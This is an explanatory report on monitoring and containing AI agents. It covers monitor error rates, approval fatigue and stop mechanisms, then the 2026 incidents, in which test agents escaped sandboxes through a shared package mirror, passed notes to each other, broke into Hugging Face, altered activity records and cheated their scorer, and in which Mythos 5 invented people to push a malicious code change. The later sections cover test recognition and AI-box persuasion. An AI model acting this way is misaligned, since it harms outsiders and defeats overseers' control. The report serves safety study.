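| One monitor | 83 | 5,000 | 1.6% |
| Alert if either monitor flags the action | 97 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Alert only if both flag it | 69 | 25 | 73% |

Requiring both flags keeps the number of alerts manageable but misses almost a third of the harmful actions. A company could use the looser rule for minor responses, such as telling the agent to try another way, and the stricter one for waking somebody up.

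The assumption that monitors make independent errors is doubtful. Two copies of one model with similar instructions will probably misread the same ambiguous request. Monitors that use different information are more likely to make different mistakes. Anthropic describes auto mode and chain-of-thought monitoring as complementary for this reason. A model that hides its reasoning may still take an action that breaks a rule, and written reasoning may reveal what a model intends when its actions look harmless.

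### People who approve almost everything

A person who approves each action is also a monitor. Anthropic found that users accepted about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic attributes these high rates to **approval fatigue**, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows.

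A high approval rate doesn't prove this by itself. In the worked example, only one action in 10,000 is harmful, so a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of actions. Better evidence comes from an experiment commissioned by Anthropic, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

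Testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also not risking their own files, and developers working on their own projects may be more careful. But extra care would have to make a very large difference to close the gap.

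The experiment is also a rare test of whether two monitors, here auto mode and the testers, fail independently. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers rejected 6 that auto mode allowed. The number of commands both blocked and the number both allowed can be calculated from the totals.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
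| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If auto mode's and the testers' errors had been independent, about 100 commands would have got past both. The actual number was 110. Testers rejected 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so also requiring a tester's approval would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%.

### Fewer prompts and a larger job for the boundary

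Claude Code's command sandbox cuts approval prompts by 84%, so a session with 50 prompts would have about 8. If attention falls as prompts accumulate, people will probably read the remaining ones more carefully. Those prompts also tend to concern something outside the sandbox's limits, which gives the user more reason to consider them.

The improvement may be modest, because even testers early in a session missed about five in six dangerous commands, and the later decline could be partly due to tiredness rather than the number of prompts. People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, though many of those rejections probably concern the plan's quality rather than its safety.

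Many users have already turned off permission prompts without setting up a boundary to contain the agent instead. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks. Auto mode is a clear improvement for those users. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new ones. They also interrupt the agent more often, but this helps only if they notice that something is going wrong.

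When a sandbox replaces an approval prompt, nobody reviews the command before it runs. The lists of permitted files and destinations must then prevent harm on their own, so an operator should write them without counting on human approval. Someone still needs to review edits inside the project afterward to catch bad ones.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is defensible despite the experiment, because examining one important change is a different task from clicking through dozens of prompts in an afternoon.

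### From an alert to a stop

A false alarm from auto mode causes little more than a retry, because a blocked agent usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user how to proceed, or ends the run if there is no user interface. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average to collect 20 blocks, so one that reaches 20 much sooner is worth investigating.

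A laboratory needs a more elaborate process because it has many runs going at once and alerts may arrive at night. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes who responds to alerts.

1. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass possible problems to slower automated investigators.
2. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system picks up concerning activity.
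3. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under the last rule, doubt leads to a pause. That would be unworkable if 98% of pages were false, so the automated investigators have to remove most false alarms first. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

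Under the August rules, the teams should pause a run, but there is no automatic pause if all three teams fail to answer the page. Control Room, a central system that OpenAI announced in November, partly closes this gap. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026) reports that a monitor can either raise an alert or pause a job directly, depending on the risk.

To stop a job, the monitor sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the server running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, model output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The delay arises because servers briefly store the results of earlier permission checks. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers, which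 engineers call failing closed. An outage therefore delays some of OpenAI's research, but it doesn't leave a model running without a way to stop it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the wider set of safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), one of them stops a training job without a human decision if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

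When people do decide whether to pause a run, they account for most of the delay. Under the August targets, up to an hour can pass between the monitoring system's first sign of trouble and the decision to pause. An agent that runs 30 commands a minute could run 1,800 in that hour, but only about 17 in the 35 seconds after the order. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites an OpenAI case in which monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. In June, after a different alert, OpenAI's on-call staff had advised that an evaluation didn't need to stop, a decision the next section discusses.

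Cutting off a model's output doesn't by itself end a program that the agent has already started. The operator also has to shut down the sandbox and revoke any credentials the agent could use.

### What outsiders can check

Most of these error rates and response times come from the companies themselves. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

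They also concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026). The public version has an appendix on internal monitoring that includes test results and limitations, but without those examples it could give readers too favourable a view.

The reviewers had more information than the public, but they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the report's evidence supported the conclusion, but not whether the monitors performed as described. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review. METR says that nothing was redacted and that no conclusions changed.

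METR had much more access, including extensive non-public data from Anthropic, for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). That review covers a different risk, so it doesn't settle how good the monitoring is.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. A detection rate on a fixed set of attacks is closer to such a claim than most of what companies publish. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI safety, attacked auto mode and shared some of its successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never received. Auto mode now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously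 caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

A test like this covers the classifier but not the people who respond to its alerts. To test their response, an outsider could set off a harmless alert at an unannounced time and measure how long the run continues.

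## The containment failures of 2026

In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and AISI acted against real people and companies outside the tests. Anthropic searched its records that summer and found four similar cases. AISI shut down its test within an hour of the first alert. But OpenAI's staff investigated an alert on 27 June and let the test continue, and two weeks later the agents broke into Hugging Face.

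### How OpenAI isolated its test agents

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can find a software flaw and build a working attack on it. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its products, so protecting outsiders depended on the containment.

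Each run had its own container, and separate controls governed its network access. The agents had no direct internet connection, so they requested software packages from a mirror inside OpenAI's research environment. The mirror ran JFrog's Artifactory.

Many workloads shared one login to the mirror, where agents could save files as well as download packages. Separate runs could therefore leave messages for each other there (a storage channel, in Lampson's terms), and agents did so. They also used the mirror to reach the internet, which their sandboxes could not access directly.

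### The warnings before the breach

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Saved a first file of their own on the mirror | No known response |
| 12–13 May | Left notes on the mirror asking other agents for missing files | No known response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the mirror | An internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access at around this time |
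| 26 June | Gained administrator rights on the mirror | No known response that day |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network, which set off an alert | Investigated, and advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the mirror until it failed | Took it offline, revoked the agents' logins and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | Had resumed the tests on 7 July |
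| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Didn't notice |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure, which set off another alert | Began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

The first known attempt to get out through the mirror was on 8 May. OpenAI had unintentionally given an agent in training an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive without internet access. The agent tried to make the mirror fetch the documents and failed, but left a file behind. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note asking whether another agent had it. Others found such notes and added their own. The shared login let them do this without exploiting a software flaw.

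By 27 June the responders had traced the network scan to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the mirror as a message board and as a way into other systems. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff advised letting the run continue, though it concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The July repair addressed the server but not the agents' behaviour. Responders removed the shared login from new workloads and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. But the leaders of the incident response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, even though responders had described it a week earlier. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. They soon also found another way to leave messages on the mirror.

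The delay since May also affected the research model, which was still in training while agents had the message board and the unintended internet access. OpenAI found that training had rewarded the model for some out-of-bounds probing of its environment. A leak left open during training can therefore teach a model to look for others.

### The breach and its discovery

On 9 July, two agents separately took full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent instead got out through the package mirror, which was an exception to the general rule against internet access.

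The agents guessed that Hugging Face might store solutions to their tasks. They used logins that its users had accidentally made public, and flaws in its systems, to run code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets. They also obtained passwords and keys for its live systems and copied four private code repositories.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own. InfoQ's *Swarm of OpenAI Agents Exploit Artifactory Zero-Day to Escape Sandbox* reports that the company used language models to help detect unusual activity, and later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attackers. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack logs because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware, which also kept the logs and any secrets in them inside the company.

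Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer, unaware of its own part in the attack. The alert on 19 July was about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. Between that alert and the first shutdowns, agents read 956 stored secrets and took over a server through a publicly known Linux flaw. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI told the public the next day.

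### What outside investigators could establish

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, examined the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

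The agents had a general method of cheating within four hours, so they no longer needed to steal answers. They kept going because they wrongly believed the automatic scorer would fail them if their cheating was obvious. Learning how the scorer worked was the most common reason they gave for joining the attack. Agents altered some records of their activity, but the investigators didn't see them change the original transcripts the investigation relied on.

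According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, three researchers had six days to review 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. They don't believe that agent deceived them, but they can't confirm this.

The investigation didn't cover the safeguards, the planned repairs or anything the agents did in May. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but no independent investigator has published a check of OpenAI's account of who saw which alert and what they decided.

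### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI required microVMs for all workloads in this research environment and at first blocked all their outgoing traffic. It also cut off access to Artifactory and later removed it from the environment. High-risk workloads now have two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster of machines, so an agent that takes over the first still has to get past the second.

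A microVM alone wouldn't have closed the route the agents used in July, because their traffic went through a service they were allowed to contact. Removing that service closed the route. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had patched the known weaknesses but kept the service, and the agents escaped again within about a day.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to the training and testing of its most advanced models. The monitoring had previously covered mainly coding agents used by staff. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about their plans, but OpenAI made the estimate with hindsight and no outsider has tested it. An earlier alert would not necessarily have led to an earlier stop, as the events of 27 June show. The new rule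 that staff should pause a run when in doubt may therefore matter as much as the new monitors.

Another OpenAI result suggests that the test's bare setup made attacks more likely. In preliminary experiments, models attacked infrastructure less than 1% as often when they ran with the standard harness and instructions of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Testers could easily add similar instructions, but these might also change the ability that the test is supposed to measure.

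The repairs in July and August didn't solve the problem. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes new offline environments and attacks on them by the company's strongest models. Those models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. OpenAI has since resumed frontier training with stronger defences, but the findings are a reason not to rely on compulsory microVMs alone.

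### AISI's test with an open network

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise on two simulated networks, which seven models attempted in 122 runs. The agents had internet access from the start so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. Virtual machines separated them from the institute's other systems. No agent tried to break out of the virtual machines, so the incident provides no evidence of how strong they were.

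In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to an open-source project and invented several people to press for its approval.

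The project's maintainer rejected the change. The intended victim, a member of the public, was suspicious of the code and opened it in an ordinary sandbox, which protected them. AISI found no resulting harm but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff began to review the run within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They responded much faster than OpenAI did, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. AISI had no monitor that followed the test itself as it ran, so the alert came from general network monitoring.

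The agents' instructions only partly explain the failures. OpenAI notes that the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems that weren't. AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed. Yet agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

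AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) reports that AISI has tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and revised its test design, and can resume most of its work.

### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 may have attacked the maintainer because it mistook a real person for part of the exercise, since it called the people it targeted "personas" during the run. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the run from just before the attack, with simulated tools that couldn't affect anyone (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

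The researchers edited the harness's summary of the earlier conversation, removing misleading words such as "persona" and adding up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Even with 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. But when the researchers asked it directly, about four were enough for it to usually answer that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

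The researchers then added a section explicitly telling the model not to attack, but it continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%. The researchers also counted preparations as attacks, so some of these runs might never have reached the victim. Even if a written rule fails in only a few per cent of runs, it can't replace a network boundary.

Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. It took a file of instructions for Claude in the project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such a file. Sometimes it cited the date being 2026, although it really was 2026. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let it carry on, a pattern they call "motivated reasoning".

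A second experiment placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given when it didn't attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
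| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model held back mainly by obstacles might attack once it becomes more capable. The newer Anthropic models' low rates are also hard to interpret, because these models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their behaviour was being tested. That could explain part or all of the improvement. GPT-6 Astra might act differently with real tool results, since in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the ones it received were fabricated.

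### A network left on by mistake

The four cases of unauthorised access that Anthropic found all came from hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a January case involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The case came to light only in August. Claude had been told something false about its surroundings in these tests, but Mythos 5 had accurate information in AISI's replays and attacked anyway.

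### Five causes, and what tools could have done

| Cause | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in software | Unknown flaws in the mirror and a public one in Linux | Agents had no need to escape | The network was already open |
| Excessive permissions | A shared login that could save files, and a mirror with internet access | Open internet access | Internet access that nobody intended |
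| Impossible or faulty tasks | 198 of 898 tasks that no model has solved | Faulty prompts in some runs | False information about the network |
| Missing monitoring | Reasoning monitors didn't cover this research | No monitor built for the test | Only later searches found the cases |
| Slow response | 22 days from the June alert to the shutdown | About an hour after the alert | About seven months until the discovery of the January case |

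Open-source tools could have addressed **excessive permissions** more fully than the other causes, and suitable tools already existed. At AISI, a proxy that allowed downloads but blocked uploads would have stopped the malicious code change and the messages to strangers. The institute already used finer network controls in all its other tests. At Anthropic's partner, a test framework could have tried to open an outside connection from the sandbox before each run, and stopped the run from starting if the connection succeeded. This check takes seconds and doesn't rely on the settings being right.

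OpenAI could have given each run its own read-only copy of a fixed set of packages, on a server with no internet connection. The agents would have had nowhere to leave notes and nothing to relay their requests. However, a run would fail if it needed a package nobody had added.

**Flaws in software** are harder to deal with. Updates would have fixed the public Linux flaw, but no update existed for flaws in the mirror that only the agents had found. Open-source tools help mainly by leaving less code within the agents' reach. Ajeya Cotra of METR told Axios that relying on secure test environments alone is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will search for holes if they have the same motivations. OpenAI's experience with the rebuilt mirror supports this, but the AISI and Anthropic incidents don't, because nobody had closed the network in those cases.

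**Impossible tasks** made the agents' behaviour at OpenAI much worse. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47). A test framework could require a working reference solution before it runs a task, which would catch missing files and faulty prompts. It couldn't easily vet a task so hard that nobody knows whether a solution exists.

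**Missing monitoring** could partly have been addressed with existing software. AISI's own framework, Inspect, already offered approval policies for tool calls. But a monitor that accepts a model's explanations might have let the attack pass. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its own monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a similar incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made the behaviour appear justified. A simple rule that flags any new account on a public website wouldn't depend on the model's explanations.

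**Slow response** is the cause that better tools could have helped least. Software can stop a run within seconds, but somebody has to decide beforehand which alerts should trigger a stop. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring tool worked and the responders correctly identified the source, but they needed a rule to stop the run by default and someone with the authority to enforce it.

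## Why a system that may act strategically is harder to contain than ordinary software

Many of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to learn how their scorer worked, because they believed it would fail them for obvious cheating. Ordinary malicious software may search a disk for cloud keys, but it follows steps that its author fixed in advance. This difference affects how much an operator can conclude from a sandbox's good record.

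### What counts as strategic behaviour

A system behaves **strategically** when it chooses its actions partly by predicting how overseers or safeguards will respond. Researchers can test for this by keeping the task the same and changing only what the system can learn about its oversight. Suppose an agent asked to repair auth.ts deletes a failing test when told through the harness that nobody will review the edit, but repairs the code when told that someone will. The agent is acting strategically if a prediction about the reviewer causes the difference.

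The definition doesn't require awareness or ill will. It also covers an agent that asks before running a risky command because it predicts that the user would object, which is behaviour operators want. Such predictions become a problem when they help a system do something its overseers would have refused.

A bug can also make an ordinary program delete the wrong file, but the program doesn't predict how people will respond. Some bugs disappear when a programmer attaches a debugger, but only because the debugger changes the program's timing.

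Obeying a prompt injection also differs from acting strategically, because the agent merely follows the attacker's text, even though the attacker may have planned around the safeguards.

Persistence is the hardest behavior to distinguish from strategy. An agent that can't download a package from one server may try a second and then a third, simply because the earlier attempts failed. If it omits those attempts from its report because it expects the user to object, it is acting strategically.

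| System | What determines its behaviour | Strategic? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The temperature | No |
| Computer virus that stays inactive on an analyst's machine | A fixed check that its author wrote | No, but its author was |
| Human intruder | Partly what guards and alarms are likely to do | Yes |
| Agent that behaves better when it thinks it is being tested | Unclear from the behaviour alone | Only if it predicts how the testers will respond |

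Once analysts find the virus's check, they can rely on it staying the same until the author writes a new version, but an intruder can change plans as soon as the guards change theirs.

It is harder to tell whether an agent is acting strategically. It might behave well in a test because it predicts that testers would retrain it after bad behaviour, which would be strategic. Or training on strictly graded exercises might have given it careful habits that any test-like prompt triggers, much like the virus's fixed check. Researchers could try to distinguish these explanations by changing what happens after a test without changing how the test looks. In either case, good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how the agent will behave in real use.

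### The argument

The case for treating such systems differently has four premises.

1. People's confidence in a sandbox rests partly on tests of what runs inside it.
2. A system that can tell tests from real use may act differently in each.
3. It can search for gaps widely, and copies of it can share what they find.
4. It can act through permitted channels, including the people who read its output.

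If these claims are true, a sandbox's success with ordinary software isn't enough to show that it will contain a strategic system, though the claims don't show that it will fail.

### Hard limits

Willison built a small Python sandbox in 2026 and reported that GPT-5.5 had so far failed to break out of it. How strongly this suggests that the sandbox is secure depends on how capable the model was and how hard it tried.

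A hard limit seems to avoid the problem. If the cloud keys aren't in the sandbox, no agent can read them there, and nobody has to test the agent to know this. *Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026) argues for hard limits.

That certainty is the best reason to prefer boundaries to written instructions. But someone has to decide how much access to allow, usually based on how the agent has behaved so far. Anthropic divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage has grown with the agents' access. Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

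An agent's test results can influence where the operator sets the sandbox's limits. If those results were misleading, the sandbox may enforce its policy perfectly and still permit damage.

### Telling a test from real use

The second premise dates back to at least 2016. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human ability across many tasks. They expected many such systems to try to pass any test they recognised, even one for a property they lacked. They also pointed out that testing whether a system is safe to test may itself be dangerous.

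If a laboratory runs an agent 10,000 times and observes no harmful action, a standard statistical rule lets it be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful actions is below about 3 in 10,000, as long as the tests are a fair sample of real use. If the agent recognises some runs as tests and always behaves well in those, the sample is no longer fair, and the rate in real use could be higher.

| Share of tests the agent recognises | Runs that are evidence about real use | Highest plausible rate of harmful runs |
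|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 99% | 100 | 3% |
| All | 0 | No limit |

The laboratory usually doesn't know which row applies. AISI faced this problem with the newer Anthropic models, which often suspected a test.

Strict containment can make this worse, as Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026). Evaluations work best when the agent doesn't know it is being tested, but a sealed environment makes the test obvious. A laboratory may therefore have to choose between a safer test and a more informative one.

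Sceptics can reply that in the known incidents, agents were pursuing a task and showed no sign of hostility. Moody (2026), a writer at the technology site Techdirt, calls talk of agents "going rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism. Anthropic's cases support this reading, because Claude had been told it was in a simulation. In one run, according to Willison, it published a malicious package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

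The second premise doesn't depend on hostility, however. A system that only pursues a high score has a reason to pass tests. Babcock and colleagues imagined a capable system trained to play *Super Mario Brothers* and rewarded only for its score. It would treat bugs in the game as part of its world, just like running and jumping. Human players have used bugs in a Mario game to run their own code inside it. The imagined system would do the same to raise its score, then look for flaws in the computer running the game, and eventually escape while still pursuing only a higher score.

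The agents at OpenAI did something similar. In an interview with Axios, Ajeya Cotra of METR compared them to students who steal an answer key, then look for surveillance footage of the theft and try to replace it. The students' behavior is task-seeking, and it is also strategic because they are predicting what somebody will do with the footage.

The sceptics are still right that the 2026 incidents don't show an agent behaving well in tests in order to gain release and cause harm later. In Anthropic's cases, Claude did the opposite and behaved worse because it believed it was in a simulation. The incidents do support the narrower claim that an agent's beliefs about its situation can change its behaviour, which is enough to make test results less reliable.

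### Many copies searching for gaps

Cloud companies already assume that some of their customers are hostile, so a clever attacker inside the boundary is not a new problem. Some security specialists therefore blame the laboratories for the 2026 incidents. Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, believes that an open-weight model from 2025 with suitable tools could have escaped from OpenAI's sandbox in the same way, and that people were surprised only because they had assumed the sandbox was more secure than it was.

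One detail of the attack supports this view. The agents also ran code in sandboxes at Modal, a cloud company. Modal's chief technology officer told Reuters that a customer had left the sandboxes open to anyone on the internet, and that Modal's own isolation had held.

However, *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security company Trail of Bits, which tested GPT 5.6-Cyber against a virtual machine. The model succeeded so often that the tester concluded an off-the-shelf virtual machine isn't enough to contain an agent with strong hacking skills. Even a seemingly harmless feature such as a display gives the agent more code to attack. Cloud providers use stripped-down virtual machines such as Firecracker for this reason, so the test doesn't show that their defences would fail.

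The number of attackers may matter more than the skill of each one. Suppose one attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a gap. If 1,200 agents, about as many as used OpenAI's message board, each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70% (1 − 0.999^1200). The real figure would probably be lower, because copies of one model tend to overlook the same things. But if the copies can exchange messages, one that finds a gap can tell the others about it.

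Cloud providers also have protections that a laboratory lacks. A human customer who attacks the provider risks prosecution and has to pay for the computing time. OpenAI put its test agents inside its research network with a login to a shared server, which a provider wouldn't normally do with a stranger's machine. So the objection is a good reason for laboratories to copy the cloud providers' methods, but the providers' record with human customers doesn't apply to a laboratory that hasn't done so.

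### The people who read the output

A system inside a perfect box can still affect the world if anyone reads its output. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied the simplest case, an "Oracle AI" that only answers questions, and found that even this presents considerable difficulties. A sufficiently capable Oracle might persuade its controllers to give it more freedom, for example by pretending to be benevolent or offering a bribe. It could also answer questions in ways that gradually lead people to release it.

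An informal experiment made the worry that an AI could talk its way out of containment well known. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played an AI in a box while another person played the gatekeeper. Babcock and colleagues report that Yudkowsky persuaded gatekeepers to open the box despite a financial incentive to refuse, and that others repeated the result. The commentary *hardening against ai takeover is difficult but we should try* suggests that the experiment helped convince safety researchers that containment was a dead end, and describes a new RAND report as an attempt to revive it.

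A few role-playing games between volunteers are a weak reason to abandon a field of research. People can also resist persuasion, as the maintainer in AISI's incident did, but operators can't rely on that. In Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts, testers approved most of the dangerous commands even though no one tried to persuade them.

An operator could restrict the system's output instead of relying on the reader's judgement. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, proposed in 2012 that a boxed AI should answer only yes-or-no questions. Babcock and colleagues think that limiting the system to a few multiple-choice answers would be effective but would severely reduce its usefulness. The experiment by Rinberg and colleagues with ten yes-or-no answers suggests that this loss may be tolerable for some questions. A coding agent, however, has to deliver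 whole files, so somebody has to judge what is in them.

### Requirements for a container

Babcock and colleagues set out what a container would need if its contents might be trying to get out.

| Requirement | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| No unintended inputs or outputs | Signals through radio interference, and data left on a disk between tests |
| Logs and debugging data outside the system's control | Records that show what the system chooses to display |
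| Checks that the system can't remove or study in detail | A run that continues after an attempt to escape |
| Reproducible runs | Strange behaviour that nobody can repeat and examine |
| Secure reset | Changes to the hardware's built-in software that survive a test |
| Isolation between tests | Messages between experiments on shared hardware |

No software available in 2016 met all six requirements. The closest field was the study of malicious software, whose tools solve part of the problem. One likely reason they don't solve all of it is that analysts can study a virus without it doing useful work or behaving as it would if nobody were studying it.

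Disconnecting a computer from the internet meets only part of the first requirement and does not protect the integrity of the logs. Babcock and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of defence, arranged so that a system must break an inner layer before it can attack an outer one. Detectors, preferably in the outer layers, should alert the developers so they can shut the system down before it gets further.

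They also sort containment measures by how burdensome they are. "Light" measures take about as much effort as adopting a software library, "medium" ones noticeably slow development or the system, and "heavy" ones severely limit the system's usefulness. In 2016 they thought light measures were enough for research at the time, but probably not for systems that had shown they could improve themselves. OpenAI's offline environments are probably medium or heavier, since researchers lose live internet access.

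### Why no program can recognise every harmful program

If tests can mislead, a laboratory might prefer to prove a program harmless before running it. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no general method can do this. The paper defines a superintelligent machine as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a checker that always finishes and correctly determines, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people.

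The proof builds on the **halting problem**. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever.

1. Assume that a perfect harm checker exists.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I without affecting the outside world. If T stops, the new program then does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm if T stops on I, and otherwise causes none.
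4. The checker's answer about the new program therefore also reveals whether T stops.
5. This would work for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible, so the checker can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program on any input, and conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem for it. The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, presented this result as a prediction about real machines, but the theorem doesn't support that prediction.

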